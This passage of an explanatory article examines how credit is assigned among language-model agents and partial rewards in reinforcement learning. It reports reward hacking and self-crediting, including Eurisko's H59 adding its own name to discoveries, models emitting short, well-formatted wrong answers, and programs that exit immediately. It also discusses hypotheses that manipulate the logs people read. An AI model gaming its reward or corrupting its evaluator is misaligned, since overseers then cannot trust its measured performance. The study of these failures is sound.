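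Their first measurements showed that a contribution signal can be noisier than the shared reward it replaces. With three agents, the exact difference an agent's presence made had 0.37 times the noise of shared reward. But computing it requires grades for all the answers, and training provides only one. The researchers' unbiased estimate makes up for the missing grades by dividing by the probability that the router would pick each answer. An answer the router picks one time in twenty counts twenty times when picked. This estimate had 1.9 times the noise of shared reward early in training and 15.4 times after training, when the router had become more confident and some probabilities were very small.

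A second version kept the correct average update but avoided the division, and had 0.73 times the noise of shared reward. Training still went no better than with shared reward. Over seven runs of 500 updates, accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points with this signal, 4.6 with shared reward and 3.4 with the noisy estimate, and the differences were well within chance. The reduction in noise was evidently too small to matter. All four of the researchers' preregistered predictions about training failed.

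Ben-Gal and Tong next ran an experiment with nine agents, where the difference should be bigger if the noise explanation is right. Before training, the removal signal for one of the roles had 0.41 times the noise of the shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine. For each of two roles, they put three identical copies of an agent into the same team and trained each copy on a different signal, so that all three faced the same problems, teammates and team rewards. The other three agents were untrained.

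At the three learning rates chosen for the main test, the copy trained on the removal signal beat the copy trained on shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At the highest of those rates, 4 of the 10 shared-reward copies ended more than five percentage points below the untrained model, and none of the removal-signal copies did. When each signal was used at its best learning rate, the removal signal's advantage was 5.5 percentage points, though the 95% interval ran from 0.1 to 20.0.

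Because the signals had the same average update, this is good evidence that the slowdown came from noise. It is weaker evidence about real systems. The router in the nine-agent test chose at random, and the agents never saw one another's work. With a random router, rewarding only the selected agent is also unbiased, and the removal signal's lead over that rule was not statistically clear. Many developers also train with GRPO, which divides rewards by the spread within each group of attempts. With that division, the signal that had been less noisy in the three-agent experiment became 1.92 times as noisy as shared reward.

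Liu and colleagues' results fit the idea that small teams can learn from a shared reward. They trained two small Qwen models to summarise Reddit posts, one briefly and the other in detail. Both models received the same joint reward, minus the average over a group of attempts. The trained pair scored 94.5% on the joint reward, compared with 23.2% for two models working in parallel without the training and 36.7% for a single model.

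These scores call for some caution because the reward measured the lengths of the summaries, the overlap in their vocabulary and the number of transition words such as "however". Most of the gain came from the length measure, which rose from 25.9% to 98.7%. The agents learned to coordinate on G, but it would take a separate check to find out whether the summaries became more accurate.

### Lazy agents

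In 2017, Peter Sunehag and colleagues at DeepMind described a failure they called the lazy agent problem. One agent learns something useful first. The second agent's experiments then get in the first agent's way and lower the team's reward, so the second agent learns to do little. Sunehag and colleagues illustrated this with two footballers who are rewarded for the team's goals. If one is the better scorer, a shot by the other is usually a wasted chance, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting.

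The reward is correct at that moment, because given the players' current abilities, the team does score more if the weaker one leaves the shooting to the other. But the weaker player never gets the practice, so the team never has two good scorers. This is the same kind of trap as the one with the two components that both use file format X, because each is doing the best it can given what the other does. Subtracting a baseline can't remove the trap, because it leaves the average update unchanged.

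Sunehag and colleagues proposed value decomposition. Their network estimates a value Q_i for each agent's action from what that agent has observed, and training adjusts the estimates until their sum predicts the team's reward:

Q(a_1, …, a_n) ≈ Q_1(a_1) + … + Q_n(a_n)

Each agent then picks the action with its highest individual value. This gives each agent a learned local signal that nobody has to design, but it assumes that contributions add up. In the example of the two file formats, they don't. If they did, the scores for both agents using X and both using Y would have the same total as the scores for the two mismatched pairs, but the totals are 6 + 10 = 16 and 0. Similarly, Ben-Gal and Tong prove that once agents interact, giving each agent a single number for its contribution cannot account for the value of every possible group.

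COMA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018 and tested on battles in the game StarCraft, takes a different approach. During training, a critic (a model that predicts the team's reward) sees what all the agents do. Agent i's signal is

Q(a_i, a_−i) − Σ π_i(a | h_i) · Q(a, a_−i)

where Q is the critic's prediction, h_i is what agent i has observed, and the sum runs over the agent's possible actions a. This is the Aristocrat utility with the agent's current probabilities as weights and a learned estimate in place of G.

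Errors in COMA's critic can bias the agent's update. Ben-Gal and Tong show that an inaccurate critic doesn't bias the update as long as it serves only as the baseline and doesn't take the agent's own output as input. But COMA also uses the critic for the first term, where it does take the agent's action as input, so the agent learns from any error in the critic's estimate of what that action leads to.

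### Two language models, one doing the work

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found lazy agents in ReMA, a system from an earlier paper in which two language-model agents take turns. A "meta-thinking" agent plans and monitors the work, and a "reasoning" agent carries out the steps. Both use the same model weights but have different instructions, and every turn receives credit according to whether the final answer is correct. Lazy agents appeared even though one might expect them to be rarer when agents take turns than when they act at the same time, since a poor step leaves the next agent with worse material.

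The researchers measured how much an agent contributes by blocking the model's attention to that agent's message and comparing the model's predictions for the next message with and without the block. If the predictions hardly change, the message had little influence. In the untrained system, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew. The reasoning agent often returned blanks, or copied and summarised what the other agent had written.

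The accuracy figures below are for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Dr. MAMR is the researchers' repaired method.

| System | MATH500 | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, untrained | 75.0 | 50.2 |
| Two agents, ReMA training | 74.4 | 52.0 |
| One agent, GRPO training | 75.5 | 55.1 |
| Two agents, Dr. MAMR | 78.6 | 58.4 |

In the experiment that compared influence, the repaired method scored 78.4 on MATH500. The fall from 75.0 to 74.4 that Zhang and colleagues emphasise is a difference of three answers out of 500 and could easily be chance. ReMA training raised the average across all seven benchmarks. A more telling comparison is with the single agent trained with GRPO, which had no partner to rely on and averaged about three points more than the ReMA pair. Telling the ReMA agents not to give trivial answers raised the MATH500 score to 75.6 and reduced the difference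 in influence but did not eliminate it.

### Dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to ReMA's training formula, which divides the update for each turn by the number of turns in the run so that long runs don't dominate training. If a 2-turn run and a 6-turn run earn the same positive reward, each turn of the short run gets a weight of 1/2, three times the 1/6 that each turn of the long run gets. Lazy runs tend to be short, so training reinforces laziness more strongly than real collaboration.

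The researchers prove that the short run produces the larger update per turn unless the long run's update, before the division, was larger by at least the ratio of the two lengths. Their inequality compares the sizes of the updates, so when both rewards are negative it implies that training penalises the short run more, although they say that training penalises it less and that it keeps its advantage. Each turn of a failed 2-turn run therefore gets three times the penalty of a turn in a failed 6-turn run. The same paper describes a similar problem when training divides by the number of words or word pieces in an answer, which favours short correct answers but unnecessarily long incorrect ones.

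These effects can cancel out. Suppose a lazy first step always leads to 2-turn runs and a diligent one to 6-turn runs, and that half of each are correct. Subtracting the average reward leaves correct runs with ½ and incorrect runs with −½. Dividing by the number of turns gives ¼ and −¼ for the short runs and 1/12 and −1/12 for the long ones. Both steps get an average push of zero, so the division creates no preference for the lazy step. If lazy runs succeed less often than diligent ones, training still discourages the lazy step.

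A bias does appear if length depends on success. Suppose that after a lazy step, correct runs take 2 turns and incorrect ones take 6, and half the runs are again correct. The average push is then ½ · ¼ − ½ · 1/12 = 1/12, so training favours the lazy step although it succeeds no more often than the alternative. This could have happened in ReMA. Zhang and colleagues report that lazy runs had fewer turns early in training, which fits this explanation, but testing it requires comparing the lengths of correct and incorrect runs.

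Whatever the mechanism, removing the division seems to help. When the researchers put it back into their repaired method, the score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, fell from 52.3 to 47.9. The method has two other additions. The reasoning agent can discard its earlier work and start again, with a reward for doing so when it helps. Each step also earns a small bonus for its influence on the next one, averaged over similar steps in other runs so that the exact wording matters less. Without the influence bonus, the OlympiadBench score fell to 45.3. (As printed, the formula for the bonus has its terms in an order that would penalise influence, which is presumably a slip.)

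Rewarding influence, though, could again let an agent raise its bonus while lowering G, because a confidently wrong instruction can change the next message as much as a correct one does. The bonus had a weight of 0.1 relative to the reward for a correct answer, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Comparing the team with and without an agent

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* rewards an agent for the difference it makes to the outcome instead of for its influence. In its experiments, a Thinker writes out reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. The method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer the problem alone. The Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the Solver's solo score, so it is positive only if the team succeeds where the Solver alone fails. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver learns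 from a mixture of the team and solo results.

The table gives the accuracy of teams trained with GRPO on shared reward and on CCPO's credit.

| Model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

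CCPO scored one to two points higher than shared reward on MATH500 for all four models. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, it scored higher for three models and much lower for the fourth, which fell below its untrained score of 55.0. With a different training procedure, GSPO, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 87.0 on MATH500 with shared reward and 84.4 with CCPO. Each figure comes from a single training run, and CCPO used extra computation for the solo attempts, so the small gains could have other causes.

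There is also reason to expect little from subtracting the Solver's solo score. The solo attempt is a fresh run, independent of what the Thinker wrote, so its score is a valid baseline. But apart from random variation, the score reflects only how hard the problem is for the Solver, and GRPO already accounts for that by subtracting an average for each problem. Subtracting the solo score as well just adds its random variation to the Thinker's reward. If the team and the Solver alone are each right half the time, subtracting one solo score doubles the variance of that reward, from ¼ to ½. Ben-Gal and Tong's removal signal avoids this because it keeps the answers that the other agents actually gave. That isn't possible in a chain of agents, since removing the first one changes what the next one reads. CCPO also reshapes and normalises the credit before training on it, and any real advantage may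 come from those steps.

### Hidden gifts

Sometimes an agent's most useful action is one that no other agent sees. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards built a small grid world with two agents, two locked doors and one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent earns a further 1.0 once both doors are open. To earn that further reward, the first agent to use the key has to drop it for the other to pick up. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, so the second agent can't tell whether its partner left the key there or never had it.

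Each agent also has a reward of its own, so this isn't a purely shared reward. But once an agent has opened its door, it has nothing to gain from keeping the key and can earn another 1.0 by dropping it. The agents' incentives already favour dropping the key, but this is hard to discover because the reward comes only later, and only if the other agent has already learned to find the key and use it.

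Malenfant and Richards tried nine learning methods, including COMA, value decomposition and its more flexible relative QMIX. With all nine, the agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents that moved at random. With COMA and the methods based on value decomposition, agents stopped dropping the key altogether and often failed to open even their own doors. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't help.

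Showing each agent its own previous action did help. Combined with the agents' memory, this let them connect an earlier decision to drop the key with the reward that followed. Agents trained with a plain policy gradient then opened both doors far more often than random agents, although results varied widely between runs. COMA and QMIX still failed with the same information. Counterfactual credit depends on a good estimate of what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, and a critic has little basis for that estimate when its training data contains hardly any cases of a dropped key leading to success.

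The researchers made the successful agents more consistent by adding a correction to the update, meant to account for the collective reward depending on a partner that is also learning. The version that varied least between runs needed only the agent's own policy, but the designers have to know in advance which part of the reward is individual and which is collective.

### Team spirit

OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, gradually moved from individual rewards to a shared one. It controlled a team of five characters, called heroes. Each hero i had its own score ρ_i for things like collecting gold and killing opponents, and its reward was

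(1 − τ) · ρ_i + τ · ρ̄

where ρ̄ is the average score of the five heroes. OpenAI called τ "team spirit". At τ = 0 each hero plays for itself, and at τ = 1 all five have the same reward. OpenAI's developers wanted the behaviour that τ = 1 rewards, but they found that a lower value early in training made the updates less noisy, so that each hero could learn the basic skills of the game from its own results.

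The drawback of keeping τ below 1 is that a local gap remains. Suppose a hero can take gold that adds 5 to its own score or leave it for a teammate, whose score would rise by 8. The hero's reward is 5(1 − τ) + τ if it takes the gold and 1.6τ if it leaves it. Taking the gold gives the hero a higher reward until τ reaches about 0.89, even though the team would gain more if the hero left it. At τ = 0.5, a teammate's point adds only a sixth as much to the hero's reward as a point of its own. OpenAI therefore raised τ towards 1 during training, accepting noisier updates once the heroes had learned enough to use them.

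## Rewarding a component for being selected or credited

A common alternative to shared reward is winner-take-all reward, which gives G to the component whose output the system used and nothing to the others. It is less noisy than shared reward. Ben-Gal and Tong measured about 0.6 times as much noise in three-agent teams. But a component can sometimes get selected more often without doing better work, and this rule rewards it for that.

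### Displaced return

Suppose a router picks between answers from two agents and favours the one that sounds more certain, regardless of which is right. Agent 2 is right 90% of the time. If Agent 1 writes in a plain style, it is right 60% of the time and the router picks it 30% of the time. If it writes in a confident style, its accuracy drops to 50%, but the router picks it 80% of the time.

| Agent 1's style | Agent 1's average reward | Agent 2's average reward | Average G |
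|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Confident | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

The confident style raises agent 1's reward by 0.22 and lowers agent 2's by 0.45, so G falls by 0.23. Training still pushes agent 1 towards the confident style.

Ben-Gal and Tong prove a general version of this. Let V_i be agent i's expected reward from selection, meaning the average of a number that equals G when the router picks agent i and 0 otherwise. As long as agent i's parameters θ_i affect the router only through the agent's answers, the average winner-take-all update is the gradient of V_i. The router picks exactly one agent each time, so the agents' expected rewards add up to E[G]. Taking gradients with respect to θ_i gives

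∇V_i = ∇E[G] − ∇ Σ_{j≠i} V_j

The first term on the right is the update that improves the system. The second is the bias, which pushes agent i towards actions that lower its rivals' expected rewards. Ben-Gal and Tong call the reward that the rivals lose "displaced return". If agent 1 in the example uses the confident style with probability q, V_1 has a slope of 0.22 in q and E[G] has a slope of −0.23. Agent 2 therefore loses reward at a rate of 0.45, the difference between the two slopes.

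The same algebra applies to any rule that divides G into shares that always add up to G. An agent can then gain by making G larger or by taking a larger share of it.

The same split appears on single questions in Ben-Gal and Tong's example, where a router picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's otherwise. Agent 1's contribution is the average G minus the score the system would get if only agent 2's answer were available.

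| Who is right | Average G | Agent 1's average reward | Agent 1's contribution | Displaced return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

In every row, agent 1's reward is its contribution plus the return it displaces. When both answers are right, its entire reward of 0.8 is displaced return. When only agent 2 is right, including agent 1 lowers the average score from 1 to 0.2. Agent 1 earns nothing in that case, whether or not the router selects it, so its reward gives it no incentive to leave the question to agent 2.

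One fix would be to subtract the return that agent 1 displaces from its reward, leaving only its contribution. This is called a difference reward. A second-price auction uses the same principle, since the winner pays what the item was worth to the next-highest bidder. But the amount to subtract depends on grades for answers the system didn't use, and estimating those grades can add a lot of noise.

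### When the bias disappears

Let p_j be the probability that the router picks agent j's answer and R_j the reward that answer would earn. Agent i's rivals can then expect R_−i = Σ_{j≠i} p_j R_j between them, and Ben-Gal and Tong write the bias as

−E[∇ log π_i(a_i | h) · (E[R_−i | h, a_i] − E[R_−i | h])]

The difference in the brackets is how much agent i's answer changes its rivals' expected return. The bias is zero exactly when this difference is uncorrelated with every component of ∇ log π_i. That happens if no rival ever has a right answer, because there is then no right answer to displace. It also happens if the agents answer without seeing one another's work and the router ignores their answers, for example by choosing at random, but such a router can't pick out the best answer.

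A perfect router doesn't remove the bias either. Suppose 70% of problems are algebra and 30% are geometry, and each of two agents can learn only one subject. The router always picks a right answer if there is one, and chooses at random when both are right. Agent 2 has learned algebra. If agent 1 learns geometry, the system solves every problem and agent 1 earns an average of 0.30 per problem. If agent 1 learns algebra too, the system solves only 70% of problems, but agent 1 is selected for half of those and earns 0.35. Winner-take-all reward therefore favours algebra. Switching to geometry would then lower agent 2's reward from 0.35 to 0.30 as well. Uniform division had the same flaw in the bar problem.

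The experimental evidence that winner-take-all reward does harm is mixed. In eight small routed systems where Ben-Gal and Tong could calculate the gradients exactly, it ended below shared reward every time. With language models solving school math problems, they predicted a measurable bias but couldn't distinguish it from noise. In the nine-agent teams, where a random router removed the bias, the winner-take-all copies gained 6.5 percentage points in accuracy at one learning rate and the shared-reward copies gained 2.8. At twice that rate, the winner-take-all copies gained 2.4 points and the shared-reward copies lost 11.7. So winner-take-all reward can be better when selection is random. It is still unclear how much the bias harms language models when the router reads their answers.

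Ben-Gal and Tong leave open a further problem with large pools of agents. No single agent can change the router's choices much, so each agent's bias is small, but the pool as a whole might still drift towards answers that win selection. Checking the agents one by one would not reveal this drift.

### Dividing credit by Shapley value

Designers can try to divide G according to contribution instead of selection. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this for successful runs with the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. Each agent's credit is the amount by which the score rises when it joins the team, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join one at a time. The credits add up to the full team's score, and an agent that makes the result worse can receive negative credit.

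Yang and colleagues argue that this discourages competition, because an agent that duplicates another's work earns almost nothing and sabotage reduces the saboteur's own credit. The first claim is true of an agent that can only copy, since it adds nothing whether it joins first or last. But if two agents can each solve the problem independently, whichever joins first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each gets ½. The second agent is as redundant as it was in the table above, where its contribution was zero.

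With two agents, the claim about sabotage can be checked directly. Write v(1) and v(2) for the scores of each agent alone and v(12) for the score of the team. Agent 1's credit is

½ · v(1) + ½ · (v(12) − v(2))

Agent 1 can't affect v(2), since that is the score without it. If agent 1 lowers the team's score and changes nothing else, its own credit falls. But half of the credit comes from how well agent 1 would do alone, so it can sometimes get more credit from an action that gives the team a lower score. Say agent 2 alone scores 0.5. Agent 1 can attempt the whole task, which would score 0.6 alone and 0.8 with agent 2's help, or it can write notes for agent 2, which would score 0 alone but bring the team to 1.0. Agent 1 gets 0.45 credit for attempting the whole task and 0.25 for writing the notes.

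In Ben-Gal and Tong's theory, when credit is calculated by deleting agents and running the rest, only the comparison between the full team and the team without agent i is guaranteed to give the right average update. The Shapley value also includes comparisons between smaller teams, so it lacks this guarantee. It does give the right average update if the absent agents are averaged over their usual behaviour instead of deleted. Yang and colleagues present their method as a theoretical proposal and ran no experiments, so it is unknown how often the difference would matter in practice.

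### Eurisko and the bucket brigade

A component can also get credit for work it had no part in. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, searched for new concepts and for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. Each concept or heuristic had a number called its Worth and an entry naming its creator. At first, every entry named Lenat. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* reports that as the program ran, more and more entries named the heuristic that had produced the concept.

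*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) reports that one of the first heuristics the program produced, H59, quickly reached almost the maximum Worth of 999. The reason was unclear until close monitoring showed that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a conjecture of high Worth. Its Worth rose although it had discovered nothing, so this local signal was not factored.

Lenat found the problem hard to prevent, because the heuristics had access to all of the program's code and could have altered any safeguard. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the system couldn't modify it.

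Eurisko exploited a different kind of rule when Lenat used it to design fleets for a tournament of the space game Traveller. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat had no objection, because his goal was to win the tournament. If he had wanted designs for real warships, the game's score would have been a bad G, and an accurate list of discoverers would not have fixed that.

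Similar problems arose in systems whose parts paid one another. In the 1970s, John Holland began to study classifier systems, in which many small rules trigger one another and an internal currency determines their influence. Abram Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes an early payment scheme called the bucket brigade. A rule that produces a good output receives money and passes some of it back to the rule that activated it, which does the same. This lets a rule earn money for an early step even though success comes much later.

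The scheme was vulnerable to parasites, rules that activated useful rules without contributing anything. Suppose a solving rule earns 100 for each correct answer, and every rule passes half of its income to the rule that activated it. A reading rule recognises the type of problem and activates the solver, so each keeps 50. Now suppose the reader activates a parasite, which then activates the solver. The solver passes 50 to the parasite, which passes 25 to the reader. The answers are the same, but the parasite keeps 25 and the reader's income falls from 50 to 25. This is another case of displaced return, except that the parasite gains reward by taking a place in the chain rather than by being selected.

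The rules could in principle determine which other rules to pay, but Demski notes that this is a very complex task for a small fragment of a program. He says the difficulty split the field between researchers who kept assigning credit to individual rules and those who evolved whole sets of rules, keeping or discarding each set as a unit. Judging a whole set removes the incentive for a rule to take money from others in the set. But a useless rule can survive in a good set, much as an idle agent can earn a shared reward.

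Demski considers backpropagation, the method that trains modern neural networks, to be essentially the correct version of the bucket brigade. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the final error, which requires a smooth path from the parameter to the error. There is no such path when one language model sends text to another or a router picks a single answer, so designers again have to choose a rule for assigning credit.

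### Hypotheses that compete for weight

In 2020, Demski argued that Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating beliefs on evidence, can favour one part of a predictor at the expense of the whole. Suppose a predictor keeps many hypotheses, gives each a weight, and forecasts with their weighted average. When an event x happens, the weight of hypothesis k changes from w_k to

w_k · P_k(x) / Σ_j w_j · P_j(x)

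where P_k(x) is the probability that the hypothesis gave to x. The weights always add up to 1. A hypothesis therefore gains weight only if it gave x a higher probability than the weighted average did, and accurate forecasts earn it nothing if its rivals' forecasts were just as accurate.

The next premise is that the hypotheses are programs that can influence events. In Demski's example, they can write to diagnostic logs, and people pay more attention to the logs of hypotheses with higher weights. A hypothesis would gain little by writing something that makes the world more predictable, because the other hypotheses' forecasts would improve too. It gains far more if its message leads people to do something that only it had predicted. Over time, Bayes' rule should therefore give more weight to hypotheses that make events hard for the predictor as a whole to foresee.

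For example, if two hypotheses each have a weight of ½ and both give a probability of 0.9 to an event that happens, their weights stay the same. If one hypothesis brings about an event that it gave a probability of 0.9 and its rival gave 0.1, its weight rises to 0.9, even though the predictor as a whole gave that event a probability of only 0.5, compared with 0.9 for the first event. Demski compares this to a gene that makes the air harder for everyone to breathe, but slightly less so for its carriers. Such a gene could spread even while harming the species.

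None of this requires a hypothesis to have motives or make plans. If the predictor also has to forecast the logs, a hypothesis that happens to fill them with noise it can reproduce will gain weight too.

But the loss of accuracy is limited. Once the manipulative hypothesis has a weight of 0.9, the predictor assigns the next event of the same kind a probability of 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82. In general, the predictor assigns a whole sequence of events at least w_k times the probability that hypothesis k assigned it, where w_k is the hypothesis's starting weight. If a hypothesis starts at ½, the predictor therefore assigns the sequence at least half the probability that the hypothesis did.

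A hypothesis that causes events does lasting damage to the predictor's accuracy only if those events are harder to predict, even for that hypothesis. Suppose every hypothesis gave the original events a probability of 0.9. One hypothesis then causes different events, which it predicts with probability 0.6 and its rivals with 0.3. Its weight relative to theirs doubles each time, and the predictor ends up giving 0.6 to what happens instead of 0.9. The events may also harm people, and measures of forecasting accuracy would not detect that harm.

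The premise most open to objection is that hypotheses can influence outcomes. In probability theory, a hypothesis is only a claim about the world and can't act. Even hypotheses that are programs can't manipulate a fixed set of training data, and Demski accepts that his argument doesn't apply there. The argument is most relevant to systems that keep learning while their outputs affect the data they see next. For those systems, removing the logs might not be enough, because forecasts can also change events when people act on them.

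It is also unclear how far the argument extends to neural networks. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts one network instead of reweighting a collection of hypotheses. Demski suggests that parts of a large network might still compete, based on one reading of the lottery ticket hypothesis, in which training mostly strengthens small subnetworks that were useful from the start. This is speculative, and training would also weaken a manipulative subnetwork on every example where it increased the error. The manipulation would therefore have to improve the subnetwork's results on other examples by more than it worsened them on these.

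### Protecting the part that assigns credit

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski traces these difficulties to a difference between learning to predict and learning to act. The outcome shows what a bad forecast should have been, but it doesn't show what the alternatives to a disappointing action would have achieved, or which of many earlier actions was responsible. Demski calls this the gradient gap. Learning systems usually close it by using a predictive model, such as COMA's critic, to judge actions.

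If the parts that act can influence that model, they can gain by corrupting its judgement, as H59 gained by editing the list of discoverers. Demski suspects that a learning system therefore needs two levels, including a predictive level that learns only from its accuracy and that the acting parts can't corrupt. Lenat's protected code was a simple version of this. Demski dislikes the arrangement, partly because he thinks practical goals should influence what a system predicts and how much computation it uses to do so. He calls the whole argument intuitive and conjectural.

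Policy gradients are a partial exception, as Demski acknowledges, because their updates are right on average without such a model. However, the errors cancel only if similar situations recur often enough. A valid baseline also needs less protection, since its errors don't bias the update. A router under winner-take-all reward needs protection because it reads the agents' answers and chooses which agent gets G.

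## Dividing the goal into partial rewards

Designers can also divide the goal itself by giving one component a separate reward for each aspect of it, such as correctness, format and speed. They do this partly because correct answers may be rare early in training, and partly because a test for correctness doesn't measure other things they care about. They usually add these rewards together, and the sum becomes the component's local signal, g_i. The model can then raise the sum by collecting the easy rewards while getting worse at the hard part of the task. This failure is a local gap if G is the rate of correct answers, and a specification gap if the designers treat the sum as their measure of success.

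### A weighted sum in numbers

Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.2 each for using the right format, keeping the answer short, searching only once and quoting a source. It can always do these four things, but it answers correctly only 40% of the time, even when it works carefully. If it could work carefully while doing all four, it would earn 1.2 on average and the extra rewards would do no harm. But careful work often takes more searches and longer answers, so trying to answer correctly can mean losing the rewards for brevity and searching once.

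If careful work leaves no room for the four behaviours, it earns 0.4 on average from the chance of a correct answer, as much as two of the behaviours would earn. Performing all four without attempting the question earns 0.8, so training favours that.

Lowering the partial rewards to 0.05 each solves the problem here, since all four then add up to 0.2. But on harder questions, which careful work gets right 10% of the time, careful work receives an average reward of 0.1, which is again less than the four partial rewards combined. A safe weight therefore depends on how hard each question is for the model, and this changes during training.

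### Rewards that rose while accuracy fell

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to answer questions using a search tool. Its reward was a weighted sum of five parts. The first was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the answer overlaps with the reference answer. The second, a grounding reward, favored answers that matched the retrieved passages. The other three were penalties for tool calls, repeated queries and malformed calls.

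At step 500, the model's answers to held-out questions matched the reference exactly about 26.8% of the time. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. Verma writes that reward and accuracy split around step 1,302, though accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000. At step 1,302 the run collapsed, with answers reaching the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

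The model's shortcut was probably to search once and copy an answer from the results, since this would earn the grounding reward and avoid all three penalties. Verma writes that the model learned to "search a lot", but the log for step 1,000 shows about one query per question and a grounding score of about 88%.

The change can happen much faster. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together must have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2. The model was producing short, well-formatted wrong answers. Once these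 dominated, GRPO had few correct attempts to reinforce, which made recovery difficult.

None of the partial rewards has to be faulty for this to happen. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyse a choice between a brief method and a careful one, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 1 for a brief one. The brief method always earns the brevity reward and is correct with probability η. The careful method is brief with probability η and correct with probability η + (1 − η)ρ, where ρ is its success rate in the cases where it isn't both brief and correct. The brief method's average reward is higher by

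(1 − η)(1 − ρ)

This is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1. If η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the careful method is right 91% of the time and the brief one 10%, yet the careful method receives a reward of 1.01 and the brief one 1.10. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average updates then lead to the brief method from any starting point. The result holds for every rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for either one alone.

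They also trained language models on maths problems, with a brevity reward for responses under 200 tokens (word pieces). These results are for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last two rules reward brevity only when the answer is also correct.

| Training reward | Problems solved within four attempts | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
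| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| Correctness 0.9, brevity 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 |
| Payment only for correct and brief answers | 21.9% | 9 |
| Payment for correct answers, doubled if brief | 58.1% | 175 |

With equal weights, the model learned to reply with only a guess in an answer template. It still solved more problems than the untrained model, so this would not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition with the untrained model as the reference policy. But it lost about two thirds of what training on correctness alone achieved. In a programming test, Li and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. The model learned to write programs that exited immediately, and it solved none of the held-out problems.

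### Changing the weights

Lowering the weight of the easy reward sometimes prevents reward hacking. In another experiment, Li and colleagues simulated a faulty grader by rewarding any negative final answer. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for a negative answer, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 61.6% of problems, almost as many as with correctness alone. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with the same weights solved 4.0% and gave negative answers almost every time. For this smaller model, every weight they tried between 0.1 and 0.5 for negative answers led to the same result, and lower weights only delayed it.

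One cause is that GRPO divides rewards by their spread within a group of attempts. Suppose no attempt in a group is correct, and half of them earn the extra reward of 0.1. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the rewards become +1 and −1. An extra reward of 1 or 0.001 would give the same result, so on questions the model can't yet answer, a small weight doesn't reduce the incentive to pursue the extra reward.

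Yuan and colleagues propose changing the weights during training instead. Their method, AMRP, gives more weight to a partial reward that lags behind the others, fluctuates or has stopped improving. It multiplies a factor for each of these and scales the weights so that they average 1. The factor for lagging behind is

ln(1 + e^(5(μ̄ − μ_i)))

where μ_i is the recent average of partial reward i and μ̄ is the mean of these averages. Suppose accuracy averages 0.2 while format and length both average 1. Going by this factor alone, accuracy gets a weight of 2.56 and the other two get 0.22 each. A well-formatted, short wrong answer then earns only 0.44.

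The table shows average scores on three maths benchmarks for the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed weights, accuracy counting double | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

AMRP scored about 25 points lower than equal weights on format and length, but it was the only one of the three training methods in the table that made the model more accurate. The harm from fixed weights also depends on the training procedure and the rewards. With PPO, an older policy-gradient method, equal weights lowered accuracy by less than two points. When Yuan and colleagues rewarded helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together, equal weights worked nearly as well as AMRP.

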